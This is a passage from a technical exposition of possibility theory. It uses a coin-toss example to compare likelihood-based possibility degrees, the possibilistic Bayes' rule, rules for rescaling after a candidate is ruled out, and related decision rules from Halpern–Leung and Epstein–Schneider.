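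The argument therefore does not derive the maximum from probability theory alone. But the highest probability of the data given T, under any prior, does satisfy both premises. A prior that puts all of T's weight on the fair coin makes this probability 0.117, and no prior makes it higher. On this reading, a set's possibility reflects how well the set fits the data under the prior most favorable to it, which agrees with the earlier reading of possibility as an upper bound.

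Dubois and Prade restrict the argument to cases without a prior, and a known prior can reverse the conclusion. Suppose someone drew the coin at random from a bag of 98 fair coins, one 0.3 coin and one 0.8 coin. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the probability that the coin is fair is 0.98, and the probability that it is the 0.8 coin is 0.017. The relative likelihoods are still 0.58 and 1. They correctly measure how well each candidate fits the tosses, but anyone who used them alone would ignore how the coin was chosen, which matters more here.

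Monney also shows that the upper bound is not the only reasonable choice when there is no prior. An urn holds four balls, and an unknown number of them are white. One draw gives a white ball, so the likelihoods for one, two, three and four white balls are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. To find the plausibility of "one or two", Monney specifies how chance produces the draw, and compares two descriptions:

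- The balls carry numbers from 1 to 4, with the white balls numbered first, and chance picks a number. If it picks 2, the draw is white exactly when the urn has at least two white balls. The observation then always leaves a set of the form "at least this many", and these sets are nested. "One or two" has plausibility 0.5, the maximum.
- Chance decides separately, for each possible number of white balls, whether the draw would be white. The observation can then leave sets that are not nested, such as "two or four" or "three or four". "One or two" has plausibility 1 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625.

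The two descriptions agree on the likelihood of each single candidate, so we cannot choose between them from the likelihoods alone, although the first is the more natural account of drawing a ball from an urn. The maximum is correct when the evidence leaves nested sets of candidates, but may be too low otherwise.

### Shafer's proposal and Denœux's justification

Glenn Shafer had proposed the same rule in 1976, in the theory of belief functions. A belief function distributes probability over sets of states instead of single states, and the plausibility of a hypothesis is the total probability on sets that overlap it. Shafer suggested turning likelihoods into a consonant belief function, meaning one whose sets are nested. For the coin, the sets and their probabilities are:

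| Set of candidates | Probability assigned to the set |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.418 |
| 0.5, 0.8 | 0.537 |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.045 |

Only the last two sets contain the fair coin, so its plausibility is 0.537 + 0.045 = 0.582, which is its relative likelihood. The same two sets are the only ones that overlap the hypothesis "0.3 or 0.5", so it has the same plausibility.

Shafer gave no formal justification for the proposal and later rejected it. Applying it to each toss separately and merging the results with Dempster's rule, the theory's standard method for combining independent evidence, generally gives a different answer from applying it to all the tosses at once. Larry Wasserman later gave axioms for the proposal when the list of candidates is finite, and Denœux derived it from three principles in *Likelihood-based belief function* (2014).

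Under the likelihood principle, the data affect how candidates are judged only through the candidates' likelihoods, and multiplying all the likelihoods by the same constant changes nothing. Denœux also requires that combining the belief function with a prior, when one is available, give the same posterior as Bayes' rule. Each candidate's plausibility must therefore be proportional to its likelihood.

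Many belief functions satisfy these two principles. The posterior from a uniform prior is one of them, since its values are proportional to the likelihoods, but it puts all its probability on single candidates. Denœux excludes it with the principle of least commitment, which resembles minimal specificity and selects the least informative belief function. Denœux compares belief functions by the total probability each one assigns to sets that contain every member of a given group of candidates. The higher this total, the less the belief function separates the members of the group. Shafer's nested sets give every group the highest total that the two principles allow, so they are the least committed choice.

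This step depends on how we measure commitment, and Denœux notes several reasonable ways to do so. We could instead call a belief function less committed if it gives hypotheses higher plausibilities. Monney's second description of the urn would then be less committed than the nested one, because it gives "one or two" plausibility 0.625 instead of 0.5. Once the plausibilities of the single candidates are fixed, nested sets give every larger hypothesis the lowest plausibility it can have. Denœux's derivation therefore supports the maximum only if we accept the measure of commitment it uses.

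Peter Walley and Serafín Moral raised a different objection, showing that someone who uses these plausibilities as selling prices after seeing the data may face a sure loss. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof that possibility degrees are coherent, because that proof covers the prices a person sets after one particular result. Walley and Moral consider the prices for all possible results together, along with the chance of each result under each candidate. Denœux replies that the plausibilities were never meant as prices. This reply is consistent, but without the betting interpretation, anyone who accepts it needs another way to explain what a degree of 0.58 means.

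One such account comes from statisticians' practice of testing a hypothesis with the likelihood ratio, which often serves as the test and divides the highest likelihood within the hypothesis by the highest likelihood overall. Denœux observes that this ratio is the hypothesis's plausibility. If the coin's chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, the best candidate after 7 heads in 10 tosses is 0.7, and the hypothesis that heads is no more likely than tails has possibility 0.44. The α-cuts are the likelihood intervals that statisticians already report. When a model has a second unknown of no interest, statisticians usually give each value of the first its highest likelihood over all values of the second, which is again the maximum rule.

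### From candidates back to outcomes

The candidates' degrees do not yet determine how likely heads is on the next toss. Houssineau (2018), in *Parameter estimation with a class of outer probability measures*, describes an operator who picks any die from a box of unfair dice and throws it. The throw is random, but the choice of die may follow no stable frequencies, so Houssineau represents that choice with a possibility distribution over the dice.

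The two levels combine in what Houssineau calls an outer probability measure. The upper probability of an outcome B is

the largest value of f(θ) × P(B given θ) among all candidates θ

For the next toss of the coin, this gives:

| Chance of heads (θ) | f(θ) | f(θ) × P(heads given θ) | f(θ) × P(tails given θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.045 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
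| Largest | | 0.80 | 0.29 |

Tails has upper probability 0.29, so heads has lower probability 0.71, and the interval for heads is 0.71 to 0.80. Before the ten tosses, every candidate had degree 1 and the interval was 0.3 to 0.8.

The new interval seems too narrow. With a uniform prior, the Bayesian probability of heads is 0.68, which lies outside the interval. Yet the posterior that gives this value, (0.03, 0.36, 0.61), belongs to the credal set of f, because it gives no set of candidates a probability greater than that set's possibility. The interval excludes 0.68 because the outer measure of tails counts only the largest contribution from any one coin, 0.29, while the Bayesian probability of tails adds the contributions of the fair coin, the 0.8 coin and the 0.3 coin to get 0.32.

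We can include every member of the credal set by averaging over α-cuts, as we did for the repair bill. The lowest chance of heads in the cut is 0.8 for α above 0.58, 0.5 for α between 0.045 and 0.58, and 0.3 below that. The average is 0.62, so the interval becomes 0.62 to 0.80, which contains the Bayesian answer.

Houssineau's formula has a more serious problem when applied to the next two tosses. "One head and one tail" has probability 0.42, 0.5 and 0.32 under the three candidates. The formula gives it an upper probability of 0.32, from the 0.8 coin. The opposite event, two heads or two tails, has upper probability 0.68, so the lower probability of "one head and one tail" is also 0.32. The formula thus gives an exact probability even though the candidates disagree. The bounds are also incoherent, meaning that no credal set has all of them as its exact bounds. Two tails has upper probability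 0.146, but the lower probabilities of the other results limit it to 0.117.

In the seminar talk *What should we update?*, Houssineau (2026) acknowledges that the updated measure is incoherent and offers a repair. We choose a threshold, discard candidates whose possibility does not exceed it, and take the highest probability among the rest without multiplying by f. With a threshold of 0.1, the fair coin and the 0.8 coin remain, so the probability of heads on the next toss is between 0.5 and 0.8. With a threshold of 0.01, all three coins remain and the interval is 0.3 to 0.8. The repaired bounds are coherent, but they depend on an arbitrary threshold and do not reflect how plausible the remaining candidates are. Houssineau recommends keeping the original measure for learning and repairing it only at the end, because Bayes' rule works better with the original.

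### Bayes' rule with a maximum

A person may have an opinion about the candidates before seeing any data. The possibilistic form of Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's prior possibility by its likelihood and divides by the largest product:

f(θ given data) = f(θ) × P(data given θ) / the largest f(θ′) × P(data given θ′) among all candidates θ′

The usual Bayes' rule uses a prior probability instead of f(θ) and divides by the sum of the products. The denominator in the possibilistic rule is the upper probability of the data under Houssineau's model. If every candidate starts with degree 1, the possibilistic rule gives each candidate its relative likelihood.

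Suppose a gambler thinks the coin is fair and gives both biased coins possibility 0.4. Since only ratios matter, we can use relative likelihoods in the calculation:

| Chance of heads | Prior possibility | Relative likelihood | Product | Posterior possibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.045 | 0.018 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.69 |

The largest product, 0.58, measures how well the gambler's opinion agrees with the tosses. It would be 1 if some candidate were both fully possible beforehand and the best fit to the data. Singh, Wongso and colleagues (2025), in *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference*, contrast this maximum with the sum in the usual Bayes' rule, which measures the model's overall fit.

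The gambler's certainty that the coin is fair falls from 0.6 to 0.31, because the data favour a coin that the gambler had considered doubtful. The additional data therefore widen the gap between the necessity and possibility of "fair". Houssineau attributes such widening to conflict between the prior and the data, and notes that it does not happen when every candidate starts with degree 1.

We can also process the data in batches. If an eleventh toss lands heads, we multiply the earlier relative likelihoods by 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 and rescale to get 0.017, 0.36 and 1, the same values we would get by considering all 11 tosses, 8 of them heads, at once.

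Starting with degree 1 everywhere also avoids the dependence on wording seen in the example of life outside Earth. Suppose the 0.8 coin could be either of two coins, one copper and one silver. A uniform prior over the four possibilities then raises the posterior probability of a 0.8 chance from 0.61 to 0.76, while its possibility stays at 1. The possibilities also stay the same if we describe each coin by the square of its chance of heads instead of the chance itself. *Robust Bayesian inference in complex models with possibility theory* (2022) similarly notes that the most possible candidate remains the same however we describe the candidates. The peak of a probability density can move when we describe a continuous quantity differently.

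### What recent work has proved

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem is, roughly, the result that in ordinary Bayesian inference the posterior approaches a normal curve and the prior stops mattering as data accumulate. *Decoupling epistemic and aleatoric uncertainties with possibility theory* (Hieu, Houssineau and colleagues, 2025) proves a counterpart for the possibilistic rule. The result applies when the candidates fill a bounded region with no gaps, the best-fitting candidate converges on the true one, and the prior possibility is continuous and positive near the truth. It therefore covers a coin whose chance of heads could be any number from 0 to 1, but not the list of three coins.

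The normal curve can approximate relative likelihood well even with modest data. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, a 0.65 chance of heads has relative likelihood 0.57, and the normal curve gives 0.55. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, a 0.5 chance of heads has relative likelihood 0.44, and the normal curve gives 0.39.

Hieu and colleagues also proved a law of large numbers for averages of unknown quantities. If the quantities share a possibility distribution with a single most possible value, then only that value remains possible for their average as their number grows. The result depends on multiplying degrees. Take the repair times whose possibility peaks at three hours and falls to 0 at one and five. Under the minimum rule, an average of four hours over ten repairs has possibility 0.5, the same as for one repair. Under multiplication, the possibility is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. Multiplication assumes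 that the information about each repair is unrelated to the rest. If all ten estimates depend on the same mistaken belief about the machine, 0.001 is far too low.

Two further results single out the possibilistic rule itself. Singh and colleagues characterised its posterior using two optimisation problems. Every possibility distribution that is nowhere above the posterior solves the first, every one that is nowhere below it solves the second, and only the posterior solves both.

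Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif (2026), in *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules*, explain this in terms of information. They measure the information in a degree of possibility by its negative logarithm, so degree 1 carries none and lower degrees carry more. A rule conserves information if, for every candidate, the prior and the data together contain as much as the posterior and the measure of agreement together. For the gambler's 0.8 coin, the prior contributes −ln 0.4 = 0.92 and the data contribute 0. The posterior contains −ln 0.69 = 0.38 and the agreement −ln 0.58 = 0.54, which add up to 0.92. A higher posterior degree for the coin would lose information, and a lower one would add information that came from neither the prior nor the tosses. Only the possibilistic Bayes' rule conserves information.

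The same paper derives the rule again from five axioms for lists of at least three candidates. The data enter through a loss, a number that is higher for candidates that fit worse, such as the negative logarithm of the likelihood. The axioms are:

1. Learning from two pieces of data in turn gives the same result as learning from both at once.
2. Restricting attention to some of the candidates gives the same result before or after learning.
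3. A higher loss for some candidates lowers their posterior possibility.
4. Data that fit every candidate equally well change nothing.
5. Adding the same constant to every loss changes nothing.

These axioms are hard to object to, but the theorem assumes that the result must be a normalised possibility distribution, meaning that its largest degree is 1. Dividing by the largest product is then the only way to rescale the products, so the axioms mainly establish that we should multiply. The information argument assumes multiplication, since it adds up the information from independent sources. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif acknowledge that combining degrees by taking their minimum would give a different rule.

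The axioms also allow us to adjust how strongly the data count by raising every likelihood to the same positive power *w* before multiplying. With *w* = 1, the relative likelihoods of the three coins are 0.045, 0.58 and 1. With *w* = 1/2, they are 0.21, 0.76 and 1, so the same tosses count for less. Choosing *w* to maximise the agreement between prior and data would favour giving the data as little weight as possible, because the agreement never falls when *w* is reduced. For a coin with known candidate chances, *w* = 1 is the natural choice because it uses the actual probabilities of the tosses. When the loss does not come from a probability model, Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif suggest choosing *w* by checking how often the resulting regions or predictions are correct.

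## Ruling out candidates and rescaling the rest

Suppose the owner now reports that the coin with a 0.8 chance of heads was in a locked drawer during all ten tosses. Its degree falls from 1 to 0. The tosses haven't changed, so the fair coin keeps its degree of 0.58 and the coin with a 0.3 chance of heads keeps 0.045. No remaining candidate has degree 1, so the distribution is subnormal.

If the owner had excluded the 0.3 coin instead, the remaining degrees, 0.58 and 1, would need no adjustment. Rescaling is necessary only when an exclusion removes every candidate with degree 1.

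### Why the survivors cannot keep their degrees

To get upper probabilities for the next toss, Houssineau multiplies each candidate's degree by the chance it gives an outcome and takes the largest product. Without rescaling, the two survivors give:

| Chance of heads | Degree | Degree × chance of heads | Degree × chance of tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.045 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
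| Largest | | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Heads and tails each have upper probability 0.29. The bound on tails means that heads has lower probability 1 − 0.29 = 0.71, so the probability of heads would have to be at least 0.71 and at most 0.29, which is impossible.

A person who used these bounds as prices would buy a ticket on heads for 0.71 euros and sell one for 0.29, losing 0.42 euros however the coin landed. The loss equals 1 − 0.58, the amount by which the height falls below 1. The candidates' own degrees are also inconsistent, because "the chance is 0.3 or 0.5" is now certain but has a possibility of only 0.58. The credal set is therefore empty.

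The degrees fail because each one compares a candidate with the best on the list, and the best candidate is no longer there.

### Three ways to restore a degree of 1

The most common way to rescale is to divide every remaining degree by the height, which is the largest of them. We could also raise the largest degree to 1 and leave the others unchanged, or add the difference between 1 and the height to every remaining degree.

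| Rule | 0.3 coin | Fair coin | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the height | 0.077 | 1 | Ratios between degrees |
| Raise only the best survivor | 0.045 | 1 | All degrees but the highest |
| Add the shortfall to each survivor | 0.46 | 1 | Differences between degrees |

Division gives the two remaining coins the degrees they would have had if the 0.8 coin had never been on the list. Their likelihoods are 0.009 and 0.117, and dividing both by 0.117 gives 0.077 and 1. Houssineau's formula then gives heads a probability of exactly 0.5. That is too precise, since the 0.3 coin is still slightly possible, but averaging over α-cuts gives a sensible interval of 0.48 to 0.5.

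Recasens Ferrés and Lawry, in *Normalizing possibility distributions using t-norms*, show that the usual ways of normalising correspond to the most common t-norms. A t-norm is a rule for combining two degrees into a degree for "A and B". Each rescaling rule gives a survivor the highest degree that, combined with the height, returns its old degree. For the 0.3 coin:

- **Product.** 0.077 × 0.58 = 0.045, which corresponds to division.
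- **Minimum.** min(0.045, 0.58) = 0.045, which corresponds to raising only the best survivor.
- **Łukasiewicz's t-norm.** This adds the two degrees and subtracts 1, with a floor of 0. It gives 0.463 + 0.582 − 1 = 0.045, which corresponds to adding the shortfall.

The rescaling rule should therefore match the way we combine evidence. Likelihoods from separate tosses multiply, so division is the natural choice for the coins.

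Raising only the best survivor makes sense when the degrees express only an order, because there are no ratios to preserve. Dubois and Prade use this rule for ordinal scales and division for numerical ones. *Possibilistic Normalization of Inconsistent Random Intervals* (Joslyn, 1997) shows why the state we raise has to be the most plausible one. If the degrees are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, raising the first to 1 keeps the ranking, while raising the second to 1 puts it ahead of a state that was more plausible.

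On a numerical scale, the rule can turn a tiny difference into a large one. If the two remaining candidates have degrees 0.58 and 0.57, the first rises to 1 and the second stays at 0.57. Dividing both by 0.58 would give 1 and 0.98.

Worse, adding the shortfall can give a positive degree to candidates that the data have refuted. Suppose the original list also included a two-headed coin. It cannot land tails, and three of the tosses were tails, so its degree is 0. After the 0.8 coin is ruled out, adding the shortfall would raise that degree to 0.42.

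### The order of the evidence

The tosses were 13 times as probable under the fair coin as under the 0.3 coin. The owner's report does not affect this ratio, and division preserves it. Raising only the fair coin's possibility increases the ratio to 22, and adding the shortfall to both coins' possibilities reduces it to about 2, but nothing in the evidence supports either change.

These distortions also make the result depend on when the report arrives. Suppose an eleventh toss lands heads. We multiply the degrees by 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 and divide by the largest product, as usual. The owner's report may come before or after this toss, and the 0.3 coin then ends up with these degrees:

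| Rule for the exclusion | Report first, then heads | Heads first, then report |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the height | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| Raise only the best survivor | 0.027 | 0.017 |
| Add the shortfall to each survivor | 0.28 | 0.65 |

For example, if the report ruling out the last coin comes first, raising only the best survivor gives the 0.3 coin a degree of 0.045 and the fair coin a degree of 1. The extra head changes these to 0.013 and 0.5, and dividing both by 0.5 gives 0.027 and 1. If the head comes first, the three coins have degrees 0.017, 0.36 and 1. Removing the last coin and raising the fair coin to 1 then leaves the 0.3 coin at 0.017 instead of 0.027.

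Division gives the same answer in both orders because each step either leaves the ratio between two survivors unchanged or multiplies it by the ratio of their likelihoods. The order of multiplication doesn't matter, so the final ratios are the same. Since the largest degree must be 1, these ratios determine every degree.

This rescaling requires the report to be equally probable under each surviving candidate. Suppose the owner always names one unused coin, chosen at random, but never names the fair coin. If the 0.3 coin was used, the owner had to name the 0.8 coin. If the fair coin was used, the owner named the 0.8 coin with probability 1/2. The report is therefore evidence for the 0.3 coin. Multiplying the 0.3 coin's degree by 1 and the fair coin's by 1/2 before dividing gives the 0.3 coin a degree of 0.15 instead of 0.077.

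### Dividing by the largest or by the sum

A Bayesian who began with a uniform prior has posterior probabilities of 0.027, 0.358 and 0.615. When the 0.8 coin is excluded, the other two probabilities add up to 0.385, and dividing each by this sum gives 0.071 and 0.929. The fair coin is again 13 times as probable as the other remaining coin.

A Bayesian must rescale the remaining probabilities after excluding any candidate with positive probability. For example, excluding the 0.3 coin raises the probabilities of the other two coins to 0.37 and 0.63, while their possibilities stay at 0.58 and 1.

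The sum also depends on how many weak candidates remain. Suppose the list had contained twenty different coins with a 0.3 chance of heads instead of just one such coin. A uniform prior over all the coins would then give the fair coin a probability of 0.39 after the exclusion, while its possibility would still be 1 and its necessity 0.92. Only the probabilities depend on how finely the list is divided, as with the copper and silver coins in the previous section.

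Making the weights sum to 1 causes a further difficulty when there are infinitely many candidates. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, consider a coin whose chance of heads may be any number from 1/3 to 2/3. A uniform probability distribution over these chances gives each one probability 0, so no individual candidate would have any weight. Halpern and Leung instead attach a weight to each candidate distribution and scale the weights so that the largest is 1, which lets every candidate start with weight 1.

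### What rescaling hides

After division, the fair coin has possibility 1 and necessity 0.92. These numbers do not show that it fitted the tosses less well than the coin in the drawer, an omission that can be serious with more data. Suppose the coin had landed heads 70 times in 100. Before the exclusion, the fair coin's relative likelihood would be 0.0045, and the 0.3 coin's would be far lower. Excluding the 0.8 coin would then make the fair coin almost certain, even though the probability of a fair coin landing heads at least 70 times in 100 is only about 0.00004.

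Ordinary Bayesian rescaling also hides this. In both theories, the result is correct if the list is complete and the exclusion is certain, because one of the two remaining coins must then have produced the tosses, however improbable they were. But 70 heads in 100 tosses is also a good reason to doubt that the list is complete or that the owner is right.

If the owner might be wrong, it is better to lower the 0.8 coin's degree without setting it to 0. If the report reduces its possibility to 0.1, then after 7 heads in 10 tosses the products for the three coins are 0.045, 0.58 and 0.1, and dividing by the largest gives 0.077, 1 and 0.17. The fair coin is still the best candidate. After 70 heads in 100, the products for the fair coin and the 0.8 coin are 0.0045 and 0.1, so the 0.8 coin returns to 1 and the fair coin gets 0.045. The tosses now outweigh the report. This could not happen if the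 0.8 coin's degree had been set to 0, because its product would stay at 0 whatever the tosses showed.

### The shortfall as a measure of conflict

Dubois and Prade's measure of conflict, 1 minus the height, is 0.42 for the owner's report and the ten tosses. For 100 tosses it is above 0.99. Recording the height before dividing preserves this information and lets readers recover the old degrees by multiplying the new ones by the height.

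Leaving the degrees themselves subnormal would be less convenient. In *Removing Partial Inconsistency in Valuation-Based Systems*, De Campos and Moral warn that inconsistency between two pieces of information then spreads to everything else in the system. Suppose the system also represents tomorrow's weather, and nobody knows anything about it, so rain and no rain each have degree 1. If we multiply these degrees by those of the coins and take the largest product for each kind of weather, both degrees fall to 0.58, and the disagreement about a coin has lowered the possibility of "rain or no rain" to 0.58 as well.

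Some theories accept subnormal results anyway. The transferable belief model usually combines evidence with an unnormalised rule, as Pichon and Denoeux (2010) note. *A modification of the certainty measure to handle subnormal distributions* (1986) changed the definition of necessity instead of the distribution. For example, we could define an event's necessity as the height minus the possibility of its opposite. The fair coin would then have necessity 0.58 − 0.045 = 0.54, which is no longer above its possibility. However, "the chance is 0.3 or 0.5" would have a necessity of only 0.58, although it must be true.

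Houssineau, Chada and Delande (2019), in *Elements of asymptotic theory with outer probability measures*, note that the divisor in the possibilistic Bayes' rule always lies between 0 and 1 if possibilities also describe the observations, which makes it easier to check for conflicts between prior opinions and data. They add that a value near 1 does not make a model good. A model that assigns possibility 1 to every observation agrees perfectly with any data but predicts nothing.

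A low height can also mislead, because the height depends on which candidates were listed. If the drawer had also held a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads, the fair coin's degree before the exclusion would have been 0.44, and the shortfall would be 0.56 instead of 0.42. A more extreme candidate is a machine that always produces the exact sequence observed, which gives that sequence probability 1, while the fair coin gives it 1/1,024. Excluding the machine would leave a shortfall above 0.99. Since we can imagine such a machine for any sequence, this shortfall would appear whatever the tosses had been.

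The shortfall is therefore informative only if the excluded candidates were serious ones. A direct test of fit does not depend on which other coins were in the drawer. A fair coin lands heads at least 7 times in 10 with probability 0.17, so 7 heads give little reason to doubt that the coin is fair.

### An unlisted candidate

Another explanation for the shortfall is that the true candidate was never on the list. Joslyn's paper includes a method for this case that adds a new state with degree 1 and leaves every existing degree unchanged. In the simplest example, 0.6 of the evidence points to x and 0.4 points to y. No state is compatible with all the evidence, so x has degree 0.6 and y has degree 0.4. Joslyn adds a third state z and reinterprets the evidence as pointing to "x or z" and "y or z". All the evidence is then compatible with z, so z gets degree 1.

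For the coins, this method keeps the degrees 0.045 and 0.58 and gives degree 1 to "some other explanation". The fair coin's necessity therefore falls to 0, which is reasonable after 70 heads in 100 tosses but a strong conclusion after 7 heads in 10.

An unspecified explanation does not give the next toss any particular probability. If it could give heads any chance from 0 to 1, the bounds on heads are 0 and 1, and we have learned nothing about the next toss from the earlier ones. It is also unclear how to update the explanation's degree. If we let it give probability 1 to each result we observe, the fair coin's degree relative to it halves with every toss, whatever the results.

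We can avoid both problems by saying more about the missing candidate. If it is another coin with a fixed but unknown chance of heads, the chance that best fits 7 heads in 10 tosses is 0.7. That coin gets degree 1, the fair coin gets 0.44 and the 0.3 coin gets 0.03. The new candidate makes definite predictions, so later tosses can count against it.

### When no possible candidate remains

Suppose the original list included the two-headed coin, and the owner rules out all the others. The only remaining candidate has degree 0, because three tosses landed tails. Dividing by the height would mean dividing 0 by 0. Halpern and Leung leave the updated weights undefined in this case, and Dubois and Prade find it natural that their rule fails when someone learns something previously considered impossible.

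Adding the shortfall would give the two-headed coin degree 1. Raising the best survivor would do the same if we ignored Dubois and Prade's requirement that the height be above 0. Both would make an impossible explanation certain. The information is contradictory, so at least one part must be wrong. The owner may be mistaken, someone may have miscounted the tails, or the list may have been incomplete.

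The height would not be 0 if we had allowed for recording errors from the start. Suppose each toss has a 1% chance of being recorded wrongly. The two-headed coin then produces a record of 7 heads and 3 tails with probability 0.0001. We can now rescale, and the tiny height shows how much the conclusion depends on three recording errors.

### When the best candidate changes

The exclusion raised the 0.3 coin's degree from 0.045 to 0.077, although the owner said nothing in its favour. In the 2026 talk mentioned earlier, Houssineau points out that the other degrees can rise in this way when the best candidate changes. Houssineau uses this to explain dilation, the widening of the gap between necessity and possibility that we saw with the gambler. Here the gap for the 0.3 coin widens from 0.045 to 0.077.

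The coins all started with degree 1, which should prevent dilation, but the tosses had already changed their degrees when the report arrived. If the report comes first, the two remaining coins start with degree 1, and the tosses lower the 0.3 coin to 0.077 and leave the fair coin at 1. No degree rises, and the final degrees are the same in either order. The increase therefore comes from the order in which we learned the facts and does not indicate an error in the result.

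According to Houssineau, we can also avoid dilation by accepting an "open world", in which the truth may lie outside the list. The remaining candidates then keep their degrees of 0.045 and 0.58, and ruling out a candidate can never raise another's degree. However, we must then allow for a vague unlisted candidate, which makes prediction difficult.

### Excluding a distribution from Hose and Hanss's set

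Ruling out a candidate can affect candidates and outcomes differently, as the two workshops show. In the previous section, a machine with fault c led us to assign degree 1 to the first workshop's records, P1, and degree 0.5 to the second workshop's, P2. If the technician then learns that P1 does not apply to this machine, P2 is the only candidate left, and we have to rescale its degree from 0.5 to 1.

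Hose and Hanss's transformation assigns degrees to the faults instead of to the records. With the order a, b, c, it gives (1, 0.4, 0.2) for the two records together and (1, 0.3, 0.1) for P2 alone:

| Event | P1 | P2 | Largest with both | Largest without P1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| b or c | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| a, b or c | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As before, the most plausible fault automatically gets degree 1, so the new degrees need no rescaling. Excluding P2 instead would leave (1, 0.4, 0.2) unchanged, since all three maxima come from P1. As long as the order stays the same, excluding a distribution can only lower the faults' degrees or leave them unchanged, because each maximum is over fewer numbers.

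However, the exclusion may be a reason to change the order. Suppose the records had been (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). With the order a, b, c, the degrees are (1, 0.7, 0.1). If the first record turns out to be irrelevant, b is the most common fault. Ranking it first gives (0.4, 1, 0.1), so the degree of b rises from 0.7 to 1.

The technician must also have kept the original records, because (1, 0.4, 0.2) does not show which record produced each number. The transformation also ignores how well each record fits the observed fault. The candidates' degrees contain that information, which is why they have to be rescaled.

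### Weighted sets of probabilities

Halpern and Leung arrived at much the same rule for candidates while working on a problem in decision theory. In their example, a baker's robot is carrying 1,000 cupcakes when it falls down some stairs. If the stairs are ten feet high, one cupcake is broken, and if they are fifteen feet high, ten are broken. The robot has one probability distribution for each hypothesis. A passer-by then reports that the first 100 cupcakes are intact.

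If the robot simply conditions each distribution on the report, it learns nothing about the stairs. The first distribution still gives probability 1 to one cupcake being broken, and the second still gives probability 1 to ten being broken. This would hold even if the first 990 cupcakes were intact.

Halpern and Leung therefore update the weights of the distributions as well, using what amounts to the possibilistic Bayes' rule. The report has probability 0.9 if one cupcake is broken and about 0.35 if ten are. Both weights start at 1, so dividing by the larger probability gives new weights of 1 and 0.39. If we learn that at least 991 cupcakes are intact, the second weight becomes 0. Halpern and Leung prove that the order of the information doesn't matter as long as the final weights are defined. They also warn that the rule assumes a stable source of data. It would be wrong if someone used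 a different coin for each toss.

They use the weights to make decisions by regret, the difference between an option's payoff and the best payoff available in the same situation. For each option, they multiply the expected regret under each distribution by that distribution's weight and take the largest result. The best option is the one with the smallest such result.

| Option | Regret if 1 is broken | Regret if 10 are broken | Largest weighted regret before the report | After the report |
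|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 3,900 |
| Go back | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Open the box and check | 4,999 | 4,999 | 4,999 | 4,999 |

The report changes what the robot should do from checking the cupcakes to continuing, because it removes more than half the weight of the hypothesis under which continuing would be a mistake.

The height does not affect how this decision rule ranks the options, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number scales every regret by the same factor. Subnormal degrees would therefore do no harm here, although they produced impossible prices for the next coin toss.

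The ratios between the weights do matter. Suppose the robot rules out a third hypothesis that had fitted best, leaving weights of 0.5 for one broken cupcake and 0.3 for ten. The largest weighted regret is then 3,000 for continuing and about 2,500 for checking, so the robot should check. Dividing both weights by the height, 0.5, gives 1 and 0.6 and leads to the same decision. Raising only the larger weight to 1 gives 1 and 0.3. The largest weighted regret is then 3,000 for continuing and 4,999 for checking, so the robot would continue.

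### Discarding candidates that fit badly

Data can also rule out candidates, without the outside information used so far. *Learning Under Ambiguity* (Epstein and Schneider, 2007) sets a threshold α, above 0 and at most 1, and discards every theory whose likelihood is less than α times the highest. When each theory is a single candidate, the remaining candidates are the α-cut of the relative likelihoods. With a threshold of 0.1, the ten tosses rule out the 0.3 coin, whose relative likelihood is 0.045, but not the fair coin or the 0.8 coin.

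The remaining candidates then count equally, so the chance of heads on the next toss is between 0.5 and 0.8. Epstein and Schneider judge each option by its worst case within such a range. Houssineau's repair of the bounds for the next toss, described in the previous section, works in much the same way. Halpern and Leung object that the threshold introduces a somewhat arbitrary parameter. Weights avoid this parameter and preserve the difference between a candidate that barely passes and the one that fits best.

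A discarded candidate can return, because Epstein and Schneider repeat the test on the full list after every observation. If the eleventh toss lands tails, the degrees of the three coins become 0.11, 1 and 0.69. The 0.3 coin, which was discarded after ten tosses, now passes the threshold of 0.1 and becomes a candidate again.

Information from outside can have the same effect. With a threshold of 0.05, the 0.3 coin fails the test after ten tosses because its degree is 0.045. After the owner excludes the 0.8 coin, the test compares the 0.3 coin with the fair coin instead. The 0.3 coin's degree rises to 0.077, so it passes, and the range for heads changes from 0.5–0.8 to 0.3–0.5. The test never discards every candidate, because the best remaining candidate's ratio to itself is always 1. Like division, it will therefore keep a badly fitting candidate if the others are worse.

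Epstein and Schneider designed the rule for situations in which part of the source changes from one observation to the next. In one of their examples, a person draws one ball from each of a series of urns, each holding five balls. A single coin toss at the start decides whether one of the five is black or white, and its colour is the same in every urn. A new administrator chooses the other four balls for each urn, with at least one of each colour. The person tries to learn the colour of the fixed ball but cannot predict the administrators' choices.

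Each theory must now specify what every administrator did, so the number of theories grows with every draw. After five draws, three of them black, a threshold of 0.1 leaves a range of 0.4 to 0.8 for the probability that the fixed ball is black. With a threshold of 0.001, the range is wider after 20 draws than after five, even though the share of black balls is the same. The extra draws allow theories in which the administrators' choices are more extreme, and the low threshold does not yet exclude them. With enough draws the range narrows again, because theories in which almost every administrator made an unusual choice fall below the threshold.

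## Learning that an event has occurred

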